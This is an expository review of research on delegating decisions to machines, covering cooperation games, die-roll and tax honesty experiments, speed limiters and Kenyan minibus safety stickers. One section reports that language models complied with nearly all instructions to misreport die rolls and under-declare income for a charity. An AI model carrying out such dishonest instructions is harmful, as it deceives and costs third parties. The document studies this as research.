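With equal shares, each player pays 20 and keeps 20. A player who pays nothing keeps all 40 if the others fill the pot. If they don't, he keeps 4 on average (0.1 × 40). Each player therefore wants the others to pay, but would rather pay his share than see the group fail.

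In one version of the experiment, each participant picked one of five machines to play the whole game. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, lists them. Three paid a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units in every round. A fourth paid only if the other players' total in the previous round was 10 or less, and a fifth only if it was 10 or more. The researchers labelled the machines with letters so that participants could not tell from the names which was generous. In another version, participants themselves set the machine's opening payment and its responses to the other players.

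| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Machines that people picked | 13 of 15 |
| Machines that people configured | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three machines | 11 of 16 |

Only 8.3% of participants who configured a machine made it free-ride by paying nothing throughout, and 41% made it pay more when the others were paying too little.

This is weak evidence that people hold machines to a higher standard. The two all-machine versions combined had 20 successes in 23 groups. If delegation had no effect, a difference from the human groups at least this large would still occur about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, *p* = .20). The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play or delegate.

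Groups can also succeed more often without anyone becoming more generous. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment because a machine keeps to its plan, while a person may be tempted to stop paying halfway through or may retaliate after feeling betrayed. In a theoretical model by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, delegation changes only when mistakes happen. People who delegate may make mistakes when programming the machine, while people who play for themselves may make them in any round. In this model, steadiness alone helps, since a slightly flawed plan that a machine carries out perfectly does better than a plan that a person carries out with mistakes.

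### Reporting a die roll through a machine

Delegation has the opposite effect on rules about honesty. People often pass up a profitable lie because they don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, call this the moral cost of cheating and argue that machines can lower it. The instruction "if the die shows 1, report 6" plainly asks for a lie, but someone who only tells a machine to aim for profit has *deniability*, because they have not spelled out any lie and can tell themselves that the machine did the rest. One of their real-world examples is a writing tool that American regulators penalised because it turned users' vague guidance into reviews with specific false claims.

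To measure cheating, Köbis and colleagues showed each participant ten die rolls on a screen and paid 1 cent for a reported 1, 2 cents for a 2, and so on up to 6 cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported 6 earned 60. The researchers could see the true rolls, which tends to make people more honest than rolling a die in private.

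In Study 1, 597 Americans were randomly assigned to report the rolls themselves or use one of three machines. Participants gave the first machine a rule for each face of the die. The second learned from one of three sets of examples, which the participant chose: reports that matched the rolls, reports that were sometimes too high, or reports that were always 6. The third had a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, but let those with access to a machine report for themselves if they preferred. The results were nearly the same in both studies, counting only the people who used the machine in Study 2.

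| How participants reported | Share who were honest | Gap from reporting themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% | |
| By writing explicit rules | about 75% | −20 points |
| By choosing training examples | about 50% | −45 points |
| By setting the goal dial | about 15% | −80 points |

The negative gaps mean that people held the machine to a looser standard than their own. Random assignment in Study 1 rules out the explanation that dishonest people chose to delegate. In the main planned comparison, the odds of cheating with the two vaguer machines were 12.6 times as high as in the other two conditions in Study 1, and 20.1 times as high in Study 2.

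The dial probably exaggerates the size of the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, about as often as the participants were. Some participants may not have cared much which setting they chose. The training examples have the same problem to a lesser degree, since one choice in three was honest. The figure for explicit rules is stronger evidence, because participants had to enter a false number to cheat.

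A quarter of participants cheated by writing dishonest rules, such as reporting a 1 as a 6, which the researchers had not expected. This figure is also the hardest to explain by deniability, because someone who writes such a rule can't claim that the idea came from the machine. The form may have made cheating seem permissible, because asking what to report when the die shows 1 implies that there is more than one acceptable answer.

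In Study 2, about half of the participants delegated, whichever machine they had. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate when they had the dial or the training examples, as they should have if they valued deniability. The researchers also asked about guilt and other moral feelings at the end of each study and found no clear pattern. People cheat more when the instructions are vague, but it is less certain that this is because vagueness eases their conscience.

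### Instructions in ordinary language

Most people instruct an AI agent in words, which could be as vague as a dial setting. In Study 3, 390 people reported die rolls themselves and wrote separate instructions for a human delegate and a chatbot, with the three parts in random order. Before each part, they watched a short video with examples of honest and dishonest reporting, so they knew they could cheat.

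Principals said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, perhaps because principals were reluctant to admit what they had meant. The 25% matches the rate for explicit rules and is far below the rate for the dial. People writing instructions can hint at cheating, but they have to word the hint themselves, while the dial and the training examples offer cheating as a ready-made option. This difference may matter more than vagueness.

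Participants who delegated did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to (*p* = .12). Study 4 found a small difference in a tax game with 695 people. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross, a charity they strongly supported on average. They wanted a human delegate to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. So the looser standard comes almost entirely from delegating, rather than from the delegate being a machine.

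### Delegates who refuse

Köbis and colleagues gave the die-roll instructions to 975 human delegates and paid them up to 50 cents for matching what the principal wanted. When the principal wanted full cheating, about half refused and reported honestly, although refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

In the tax game, human delegates often compromised instead of refusing outright. When the principal wanted to declare no income, they declared none 26% of the time, part of it 39% of the time and all of it 35% of the time. Machine delegates also declared all of it 35% of the time, but they declared none 61% of the time and rarely declared only part.

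A delegate's conscience therefore already limits people who hire others to act for them, even though they did not set that limit. A machine without it lets them do more than they are used to, and an AI developer who adds the limit back may only be making the machine act as a human assistant would have. The experiment does not show whether the people delegating would see it that way, because they did not find out which delegates had refused.

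The same is true of the prohibitions the researchers added. They took instructions that people had already written and gave them to the language models again with one of three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting the roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting "under any circumstances". Each message went either into the system prompt, which a company writes and users do not see, or at the end of the user's instructions.

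The flat ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only arrangement that led all four models to be honest in most cases. GPT-4, the oldest, responded well to every message, while the three newer models mostly kept cheating under the other five arrangements. In the tax game, the specific reminder had no significant effect when it was in the system prompt. Putting a flat ban in the user's instructions is also the least convenient arrangement, because someone has to write a separate ban for each task and attach it to instructions from the person who wants to cheat.

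All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current agents may refuse far more or far less often. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) nevertheless cites this work to predict that dishonest behaviour will probably increase as people delegate more, because developers build AI systems to please their users. That prediction depends on how current models behave. The findings about people are less dated, because participants in the first two studies instructed simple programs, and principals in the later studies wrote their instructions before any language model acted on them.

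After trying all three arrangements, 74% of participants in each of Studies 3 and 4 said they would rather do such a task themselves next time. The tasks were short and easy, so delegation saved them little. The preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who cheated shared it. If honest people stop delegating first, a larger share of the remaining users will want the machines to cheat, and the gap among those users will be more negative than in these experiments.

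### Choosing a delegate who will do it

A principal can get a selfish result without asking for it by choosing a delegate who will act selfishly anyway. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) studied this with a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another. As Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe, principals who had to act through human delegates tended to choose the ones who gave the least. Recipients got less than when the principals decided for themselves. Hamman and colleagues concluded that principals used the delegates to deflect blame.

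Köbis and colleagues found the same kind of selection in a supplementary study. Principals chose among several human or machine delegates after seeing their past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest delegates of both kinds, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This matters for AI developers because a user who dislikes one agent's limits may be able to switch to another without ever writing an improper instruction.

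Two other experiments on human delegates, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues also review, suggest that blame is part of the reason. Gawn and Innes found that merely offering the option to delegate reduced generosity, because people who would have been generous in person hid behind the delegate. When Bartling and Fischbacher let recipients punish the people they held responsible, more principals delegated, since the punishment moved to the delegate. But the delegates chose fairer outcomes to avoid punishment, so fair outcomes were about as common as without delegation.

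### Cars that would sacrifice their owners

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, published by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in 2016, reports six online studies that asked people about hypothetical self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. In one study, 76% of participants judged it more moral for a car to kill its single passenger than ten pedestrians, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars*. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but approval dropped significantly when they were asked about buying or riding in one themselves.

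The studies compare people's views of their own delegate with their views of other people's delegates, so people's rejection of a strict moral rule for their own machine is not enough to show a negative acceptance gap. Measuring the gap would also require asking participants what they would do if they were driving. A woman who would not steer into a wall to save ten strangers, and would not buy a car that did it for her, has a gap of zero because she applies the same standard to herself and her car, even if she holds other people's cars to a different one.

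The studies show that people can sincerely endorse a rule and still not want it in a machine that acts for them. The air-conditioning experiments might have had different results if cooperating had required participants to give up more than a little comfort.

### What could reconcile the results

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review this research and report that delegating to machines encourages cooperation under some conditions and dishonesty under others. The experiments suggest several possible conditions, and researchers have tested only some of them.

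Vagueness is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. Köbis and colleagues varied it by random assignment and found large differences. But it does not explain the whole disagreement, because explicit instructions also led to opposite results. Writing an explicit rule lowered honesty by 20 points in the die-roll task, while programming an explicit choice made people more cooperative in the air-conditioning game.

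Planning ahead was also tested directly, in the study where listing choices in advance made people as fair as programming a machine did. Planning alone doesn't explain the disagreement either, because participants who wrote die-roll rules were planning ahead too. It could explain it if planning weakens whatever is most vivid at the moment of acting. In a hot car, that is the discomfort, so people who plan find it easier to do without the air conditioner. With a die, it may be the lie, because a person who reports for himself has to look at a 1 and enter a 6, then do much the same with the next low roll, while a person who writes a rule decides to lie only once, before he sees any roll.

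None of these experiments tests that idea, but a small change to the die-roll task would. Researchers could ask some participants to write down in advance what they will report for each face of the die, with no machine involved. If about 75% were honest, planning would explain the effect of explicit rules, but if 95% were, delegation would have an effect of its own.

Researchers have barely examined the effect of the principal's stakes. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the die, while a player in the shared-risk game could lose most of his money if the group failed, and the passenger in Bonnefon's scenarios could lose his life. The experiments also involved different rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the stakes. Researchers could isolate it by paying different participants 1 cent, 10 cents or a dollar per point on the same die. Larger payments might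 make people more willing to cheat, but they might also make it harder to pretend that a vague instruction was innocent.

These experiments also don't show whether seeing the rule against lying would change the instructions principals give. The dial contrasted accuracy with profit. The results held when the researchers relabelled its ends as not prioritising profit at all and fully prioritising it, but neither set of labels mentioned lying. The messages that did mention dishonesty went to the language models after the principals had finished writing. Showing principals the same messages above the dial would test whether people loosen their standards because they aren't thinking about the rule. If honesty rose from 15% to nearly 95%, a reminder might achieve much of what a limit would.

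The die-roll results suggest how many people a limit would affect, since a ban on misreporting restricts only those who would have misreported. It would have stopped about 5 in 100 of the participants who reported for themselves, 25 in 100 of those who wrote rules and 85 in 100 of those who set the dial. The same ban could therefore meet much more resistance when it applies to a machine, even if each person who wanted to cheat minded it equally in both cases. But those 85 might give up 25 cents without complaint.

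## Who accepts a speed limiter, and on whose vehicle?

About half of American drivers say they would accept a device that holds their own car close to the speed limit, and more say they would accept one that only warns them. British drivers who lived with a limiter for four months let it slow them much of the time but often overrode it on motorways. Nearly all of this evidence is about limits on people's own driving, not limits on someone driving for them. The closest evidence on the second kind comes from American trucking, where large companies asked the government to limit every heavy truck and drivers who own their trucks fought the plan.

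Participants in the experiments on cooperation and honesty were free to break the rule, but a speed limiter imposes one. It therefore shows what people do when a limit restricts them.

### How the systems work

*Intelligent speed assistance*, or ISA, detects the speed limit on the road and reacts when the driver exceeds it. It finds the limit using satellite positioning and a digital map, a camera that reads road signs, or both. Older limiters, which many trucks carry, have a single fixed maximum. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows* (2024) points out that operators have to set that maximum for the highway, so it does nothing to stop speeding in towns. The institute (IIHS) is an American research body funded by car insurers.

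ISA comes in three main forms. The first, an advisory limit, sounds a tone, flashes a symbol or vibrates the accelerator pedal, and leaves the speed to the driver. The other two are intervening limits. One makes the pedal push back against the driver's foot, though the driver can press through it. The other stops the engine from responding to the pedal once the car reaches the limit, but most designs let the driver override this by pushing a button or pressing the pedal to the floor.

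The systems that restrain drivers most would also prevent the most injury crashes, according to British estimates cited in *ISA in the USA* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024). If every car had them, warnings would cut injury crashes by about 3%, a limiter with an override by 12%, and a limiter without one by 29%.

### What American drivers say they would accept

Reagan and Cicchino surveyed 1,802 American drivers for IIHS in 2023. They randomly assigned each person to read about one of three forms of ISA, so no respondent compared them. In every version the driver could turn the system off for a trip, but it came back on the next time the car started. The table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement.

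| Statement | Warning | Pedal resistance | Limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system would be acceptable | 64 | 50 | 52 |
| I would keep it turned on | 61 | 48 | 45 |
| Acceptable if it acts at 1–2 mph over the limit | 33 | 30 | 25 |
| Acceptable if it acts at 5 mph over | 52 | 39 | 34 |
| Acceptable if it acts at 10 mph over | 79 | 58 | 54 |
| I would want it if it cut my insurance costs | 72 | 69 | 68 |
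| I would want it if 60–80% of other cars had it | 65 | 51 | 52 |

The speed at which the system acts mattered more than how it acts. Acceptance of both the warning and the limiter more than doubled when the threshold rose from 1–2 mph to 10 mph over the speed limit. But a 10 mph margin makes the limiter much weaker. Someone who drives at 75 mph where the limit is 65 would give up nothing by accepting it. The 54% who accept a limiter with that margin therefore include an unknown number of people it would never slow down.

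The European Union's rules are close to the strictest version in the survey. A warning must start once the car has been at the limit for six seconds, and a speed control must act within a second and a half of the car exceeding it. Reagan and Cicchino expect that many Americans would stop using a system with such narrow margins.

An insurance discount narrowed the gap between the warning and the limiter. The warning was 12 points more acceptable overall, but only 4 points more popular when the systems came with cheaper insurance. Many people who dislike a limiter would apparently accept one for money, perhaps for a modest amount. However, the system would earn the discount by showing the insurer that the driver does not speed, so some people may also have liked getting credit for how they already drive.

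Reagan and Cicchino's results are weak evidence that drivers would accept ISA more readily if others had it. The share who would want a limiter if most other cars had one was 52%, the same as the share who found it acceptable with no such condition. People who would want ISA once most cars had it were also more likely to say they would keep it on, and Reagan and Cicchino suggest that attitudes may improve as the system spreads. But this link is between two favourable answers from the same people, so it doesn't show that wider use would change anyone's mind. There is still a good reason to expect some effect. In a 2018 review of earlier trials, which Reagan and Cicchino summarise, drivers with ISA complained of being "rolling speed bumps" and worried about tailgaters, and both problems would shrink if the cars behind them had it too.

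Nearly half of the respondents who read about an intervening system said they would override it frequently (46% for the pedal and 49% for the limiter). After statistical adjustment, frequent speeders were 21% less likely than rare speeders to find ISA acceptable. Yet they were just as likely to say they would keep it on, and 46% more likely to accept a system that acts at 1–2 mph over the limit. The adjustment may hide some of their dislike, because it compares frequent and rare speeders who find ISA equally useful, and some speeders may dislike ISA because they find it useless.

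The survey offers slight evidence about limits on delegates. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how useful ISA would be to them on various roads and how much it would benefit other kinds of driver. Those who read about the limiter gave average ratings of 3.6 for its usefulness to themselves, 3.8 for its benefit to taxi and rideshare drivers, 3.9 for truck drivers, and 4.3 for both young drivers and reckless drivers. Respondents thus saw only slightly more value in limiting a hired driver than in limiting themselves, and much more in limiting drivers they thought dangerous. Even the small difference may come from the wording, because a limiter could benefit a taxi driver even if neither he nor his passengers wanted it.

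### Four months with a limiter

The best record of how drivers respond to a limiter comes from trials in Leeds and Leicestershire, England, between 2004 and 2006, which Lai, Chorlton and Carsten describe in *Overall Field Trial Results* (2007). The researchers fitted limiters to twenty estate cars and lent them to successive groups of drivers for six months each. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. Drivers could override it by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or flooring the accelerator, and it re-engaged when the car dropped below the limit or entered a road with a different one. Seventy-nine drivers supplied usable data.

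The table compares how much they sped in the first month with how much they overrode the limiter later.

| Speed limit | Distance driven above the limit, first month | Distance driven with the limiter overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2% | 13.3% |
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 16.3% |

On 30 mph roads, drivers overrode the limiter for about a fifth of the share of distance over which they had previously been speeding. On 70 mph roads, mostly motorways, they did so for about half. This fits what drivers told the researchers, which was that they found the limiter frustrating on motorways and when overtaking but welcomed it in bad weather and near children. They may therefore accept a limit more readily when they can see whom it protects. The figure for 20 mph roads fits less well, but only about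 half of the participants ever drove on one, and most of those did not go far.

The engineers also gave the limiter some slack so that cars could hold their speed uphill, which let a car drift a little over the limit on the flat. On 30 mph roads, drivers still covered 35% of the distance above the limit while the system was active, most of it without overriding the limiter. A driver who wanted to do 33 in a 30 zone had little need to press the red button. Drivers would probably have overridden a strict limiter more often.

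Drivers' satisfaction with the speed limiter dipped in the first month of use, then rose steadily, and was highest after the researchers had switched the system off. But according to the cars' records, drivers overrode the limiter more often the farther they had driven with it. In questionnaires, they reported no increase in overriding between the early and later months. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that its customers were getting used to the limit, and missed that they were also overriding it more often.

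Some of the results look like mild reactance. After using the limiter, participants believed more strongly that speeding would make them feel good, as reactance theory predicts for a restricted option. However, they did not feel less in control of whether they sped, probably because the override left them free to do so. By the end of the trial, they also intended to speed less than at the start and were less convinced that speeding would get them anywhere sooner. An override may make people more willing to accept a limit if it protects their sense of freedom, but it also lets them escape the limit.

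After the trials, 54% of the drivers asked said they would have the system in their own car if using it were voluntary. The figure was 65% among those who had started with a weak intention to speed and 45% among the others. The overall figure is similar to those from the American surveys, although these drivers had used the system. They were also volunteers, many of whom had answered a newspaper advertisement, so they were probably more open to the idea than most drivers.

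Some participants opposed making everyone use ISA but would impose it on certain groups: 87% of them on speeding offenders, 61% on novices and 48% on professional drivers. Judging by the percentages, probably only about two dozen people answered, but they too cared more about how dangerous drivers were than about whether they drove professionally.

Drivers in trials elsewhere also preferred gentler systems. Lai and colleagues report that in Swedish trials between 1999 and 2002, half of the drivers who had a display of the speed limit would have paid to keep it, compared with 34% of those whose system gave warnings and between 4% and 29% of those whose pedal resisted. In an early Danish trial, 19 of 20 drivers thought ISA was suitable for selected groups, but this is little evidence of whether they wanted it themselves.

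### Drivers at work

Half of the British trials used "fleet" drivers, who worked for local councils or a private company. These drivers resemble delegates because they drive partly on an employer's business. If people accept a limit more readily when working for someone else, fleet drivers should have overridden the speed limiter less than private motorists did. Overall they did so slightly less, but while they overrode it less on 30 mph roads, they overrode it more on 70 mph roads. The two groups also drove different mixes of journeys, so little of the difference can be attributed to employment.

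The researchers also fitted a limiter to a delivery truck, which one employee of a parcel company drove for nine weeks. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *Executive Summary of Project Results*, report that he disliked it from the start, and increasingly so over time. He thought it made driving more stressful and more dangerous, and he would not have wanted it in his truck even as an option. Yet he overrode it only once on 50 mph roads and never on 40 mph roads. He overrode it more often on 30 mph roads, but for less than 0.5% of the distance. One driver is weak evidence, but his case is a reason not to treat an unused override as consent. He may have kept to the limit because he was at work, because researchers were recording him, or because his route gave him few chances to speed.

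### Since Europe required it

The EU has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new models since July 2022 and in every new car sold since July 2024. According to the annex to the rules from the Council of the EU, a car must display the speed limit and have either a warning or a speed control, so a carmaker can comply without installing a speed control. Drivers may switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

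That reset makes the switch-off figures more informative, because a driver who doesn't want ISA has to switch it off on every trip.

EU technical rules (EUR-Lex, 2023) require carmakers to tell the authorities what share of time or distance people drive with the speed assistance system on and off, how much they observe or override the limit, and how long they typically leave the system on before switching it off. Carmakers must give the on-off figures separately for sounds, vibrations, pedal feedback and speed control. These data could show whether people tolerate warnings or interventions better on real roads, but the publicly available figures come mainly from surveys.

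The consumer organisation Which? asked drivers in Britain, where carmakers sell many of the same models, about their cars' safety features. Its *Is technology ruining new cars* reports that 46% turned speed assistance off at least some of the time, more than for any other feature. Most of them said they felt they didn't need it. By contrast, half of those who turned off lane-keeping systems, which steer the car back towards its lane, found them dangerous, annoying or distracting. Drivers could therefore be rejecting help with their speed because they are confident in their own driving, which may also explain why people chose higher speeds when they imagined driving than when they imagined being passengers.

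Truck drivers seem to switch ISA off less than car drivers do. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, reports in *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) that 16% of more than 500 German truck drivers turned it off, against 56% for lane keeping. The difference between this 16% and the 46% for car drivers is weak evidence that people accept more limits at work than in their own cars, because the surveys used different questions in different countries. EU law has also long capped heavy trucks at 90 km/h, so a truck driver on a motorway seldom goes fast enough to set off a warning.

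Drivers can also accept the speed limit but reject a system that gets it wrong. Which? notes that a camera may read a sign meant for a parallel road. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* describes tests by Thatcham Research, a British centre for vehicle safety, which suggest that official checks miss many such errors. Those checks measure accuracy over the distance travelled, whereas Thatcham looked at the points where the limit changes. A car can be right for nearly all of a long road and still misread the sign at the end, where the driver notices. A driver who silences a system after it displays a 30mph limit on a motorway may therefore not object to speed limits themselves.

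Drivers may also not prefer warnings once they have heard a few hundred of them. Reagan and Cicchino's respondents read about a bell that was "noticeable but unobtrusive". In its comments on the draft EU rules, ETSC cited a 2020 study in which drivers found sounds the most annoying way to be told about their speed. It also cited a survey by the carmakers' association, which found that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off a system that used sounds. ETSC wanted the rules to allow only a pedal that pushes back or a speed control. The Swedish drivers, however, had used their systems and still valued the resisting pedal least. One possible reason for the disagreement is that drivers can escape a sound by turning it off, while a pedal keeps resisting them until they turn it off.

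American drivers had already rejected a machine that enforced seat-belt use every time, though they later came to live with laws that they could break on a given day. Most new cars of the 1974 model year had an ignition interlock, which federal rules had in effect required. It kept the car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts, and even a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could trigger it. Drivers complained to Congress, many had the device disconnected, and in October 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring it. The same law barred regulators from requiring a seat-belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Ten years later New York became the first state to make adults wear belts, and nearly every other state followed. The machine was not the only difference, because the later laws also came in a decade when Americans took road deaths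 more seriously.

### The truck limiter dispute

On American heavy trucks, unlike in the car studies, the same speed limiter can restrict either a company's employee or a driver who owns his truck. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, petitioned the government to require speed limiters, as did Schneider National and nine other large carriers. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents drivers who own their trucks, opposed them. At first sight, this looks like a clear case of the acceptance gap, because principals asked for a limit on their delegates while people who do the work themselves rejected it.

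*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), a withdrawal notice in the Federal Register, describes a US government proposal for speed limiters on vehicles over 26,000 pounds. Two federal agencies proposed the limiters in 2016 and asked whether to set them at 60, 65 or 68 mph. They estimated that a 65 mph cap would save 63 to 214 lives a year. In 2022 one of the agencies announced that it would try again and received 15,638 comments. About 300 gave some support, and more than 15,000 contained objections. Both agencies dropped the plan in July 2025, saying that the safety case was not clear enough and that a federal cap would undercut states that allow trucks to go faster.

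The comments show how strongly the opponents felt, but not how many truckers or companies agreed with them. Anyone can comment, and people with a grievance are more likely to. A trade association's submission also counts as one comment, however many trucks its members run.

Money explains much of the split, even if everyone feels the same way about limits. Trucking companies have usually paid drivers by the mile. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver earns 60 cents a mile and drives for ten hours. At 70 mph instead of 65, he covers 50 more miles and earns another $30, while his employer pays for the extra fuel. The company can't supervise him on the road, so it has a reason to want a limiter. An owner-operator collects the revenue and pays for the fuel himself, so he can choose whichever speed earns him more and doesn't need a limiter to hold him to it.

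But a company can limit its own drivers' speed without a law. All recently built heavy trucks have an engine computer that can cap their speed, and many operators already use it to do so. The bus company Coach USA told the agencies in 2016 that it had capped its buses at 68 mph for about ten years. Such voluntary caps are good evidence that principals will limit their delegates. Petitioning for a mandate is weaker evidence, because a mandate mainly affects other people's trucks. A company that already holds its drivers to 65 mph loses business to anyone who will deliver at 75, and a mandate would stop this. The agencies thought the rule could put small owner-operators at a disadvantage and reduce their profits.

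The two sides did not divide neatly into employers and owners, because not every company that delegated driving to employees wanted those drivers' speed limited by law. United Parcel Service, which runs one of the country's largest fleets with employed drivers, objected that slower trucks would make it harder to merge and pass, and would add to congestion. The American Bus Association also raised objections. Perhaps a parcel company with tight delivery times had more to lose from a cap than an ordinary freight company, though UPS presented its concern as one about safety.

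Farm groups are the opponents most relevant to delegation, because many of their members pay truckers to carry their goods. They worried about missed deadlines and disrupted supplies. A farmer waiting for a load of feed is in the same position as the taxi passenger who is late for a flight. If people were more willing to accept a slower journey when someone else drove, these customers should have been easier to persuade than the truckers. But some farmers haul their own livestock, so the groups may have been defending drivers as well as customers.

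Many car drivers supported the 2016 proposal, often after a frightening encounter with a truck, but they were asking for limits on strangers rather than on anyone working for them.

The engine computers could provide a better test than the comments did. Many small trucking firms are owned by someone who drives one truck and employs people to drive the others. If these owners cap their employees at 65 mph but let their own truck do 75, on similar routes and with similar loads, they are applying different limits to a delegate and to themselves. Fuel costs could still explain the difference, because employees don't pay for the fuel they use. Comparing firms that pay by the mile with firms that pay by the hour would help show whether fuel is the reason, since an hourly driver gains much less by hurrying.

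## Do paying passengers and car owners want their driver to obey the rules?

Paying passengers seem to want a safer driver than they usually get, but there is little sign that they want one who strictly obeys the law. Uber riders in Chicago gave their highest ratings to drivers who kept a steady, moderate speed, and they minded arriving late more than driving fast for part of the trip. In Kenya, stickers urging minibus passengers to complain about bad driving reduced insurance claims, though it is unclear whether passengers complained more. Driverless taxis that follow the speed limit have plenty of customers, while Tesla offers car owners an aggressive driving setting called "Mad Max".

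### Two ways to slow a Kenyan minibus

Many Kenyans travel in *matatus*, privately owned 14-seat minibuses. A matatu driver acts for both the vehicle's owner and its passengers. *Heckle and Chide* (Habyarimana and Jack, 2009) explains that he can disregard them all because the owner cannot see how he drives, and the passengers have already paid and cannot expect a refund. He keeps part of the fares he collects, so he gains by reaching the next passenger before a rival does.

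In February 2004 the government tried to slow these drivers by law. Every matatu had to have seat belts and a speed governor that shut down the engine above 80 km/h, and could carry no more than 13 passengers. The equipment and inspections cost about $750 per vehicle. *State versus Consumer Regulation* (Habyarimana and Jack, 2016) reports that some drivers then used a second device, the "speed governor governor", to switch the first one on or off while moving. This made it hard for the police to catch them. Officers at roadblocks also demanded bribes from drivers regardless of their speed, so drivers had less reason to obey.

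Habyarimana and Jack compared one insurer's claims for matatus with its claims for private cars over the two years before the rules and the two years after. Matatu claims dropped sharply in the first month, probably because owners had taken many vehicles off the road to fit the equipment. After that month, the rules had no discernible effect on claims.

That does not show that the governors had no effect. Over the whole period, matatu claims fell by roughly a fifth relative to claims for private cars, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true change could have been anything from a halving to an increase. Private cars are also an imperfect comparison, because a matatu that is driven more safely hits fewer of them.

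In early 2008, the same researchers recruited 2,276 long-distance matatus and used the last digit of the licence plate to decide which ones would get stickers. The stickers showed graphic injuries and carried a message to passengers in English and Kiswahili: "Don't just sit there! Stand up! Speak up!" The stickers had soon disappeared in a small pilot, so the researchers held a weekly lottery for drivers who kept all five in place, with a top prize of about a week's wages.

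Insurance claims for the matatus assigned stickers fell by 50% to 63%, from a projected rate of 8% to 10% a year. Claims where the driver was at fault and claims involving injury or death fell about as much. The figures came from four insurers that did not know about the stickers at the time.

Habyarimana and Jack warn that comparing the stickers with the government's rules is only a case study, since the rules applied to the whole country and the stickers went to a much smaller group of vehicles several years later. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that passengers can restrain a driver where a government can't. Practically every matatu in the trial, with or without stickers, also already had a speed governor, which some drivers could switch off. The trial measured what stickers add to a governor, so it cannot show how well they would work without one.

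### Did the passengers speak up?

If the stickers worked by encouraging complaints, passengers already wanted safer driving but had kept quiet. Habyarimana and Jack explain this silence with a simple game-theory model in which a passenger who speaks up risks embarrassment or an argument, while everyone on board benefits if the driver slows down.

Suppose there are two passengers, and a passenger who complains loses 2 points (the numbers are invented). One complaint gives both passengers 1 point of extra safety, and two complaints give them 4 points each. If a passenger expects the other to stay quiet, she stays quiet too, because complaining alone would leave her with 1 − 2 = −1 point. If she expects him to complain, she joins in, because that gives her 4 − 2 = 2 points instead of 1. Two passengers with the same wishes may therefore both complain or both stay quiet. If a sticker makes complaining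 feel normal and reduces the loss to half a point, even a lone complaint is worth making, because it leaves the passenger with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points.

Passengers' silence is therefore poor evidence that they accept how someone drives, whether the driver is fast or slow. A passenger who is angry that a taxi is going only 65 mph may say nothing for the same reasons as one who thinks the driver is going too fast.

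The evidence that the stickers led to more complaints is thin. Eight months into the trial, drivers whose vehicles still had stickers were about three times as likely to report heckling as other drivers. But drivers had some choice about keeping their stickers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. When Habyarimana and Jack compared all the vehicles assigned stickers with all the others, they found no reliable difference. Many stickers were gone by then, which could have hidden a real effect. Drivers may also have learned to avoid complaints by driving better, or the stickers may have influenced the drivers directly.

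Another possibility is that drivers mistook the lottery for a safe-driving prize. Habyarimana and Jack think this unlikely, because a driver's expected weekly winnings were only about twenty minutes' wages.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 11,737 matatus between 2011 and 2013, according to *Encouraging Behavioral Change to Improve Road Safety in Kenya*, by the poverty research centre J-PAL. Some vehicles got stickers that just said "Travel Well", and their drivers could enter the lottery too. The protest stickers cut claims by 25% on average, about half the effect in the first trial. Stickers that urged passengers to act together cut them by 32%, which fits the idea that people speak up when they expect others to join in. Stickers with pictures of crashes cut them by 40%.

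But the researchers found no significant change in what passengers did. About 17% of the passengers they interviewed had spoken to the driver. More than half of all complaints were about breakdowns and other interruptions, and only 30% were about reckless driving. Satellite tracking of 4,405 trips showed that average speed had fallen by just 1 km/h.

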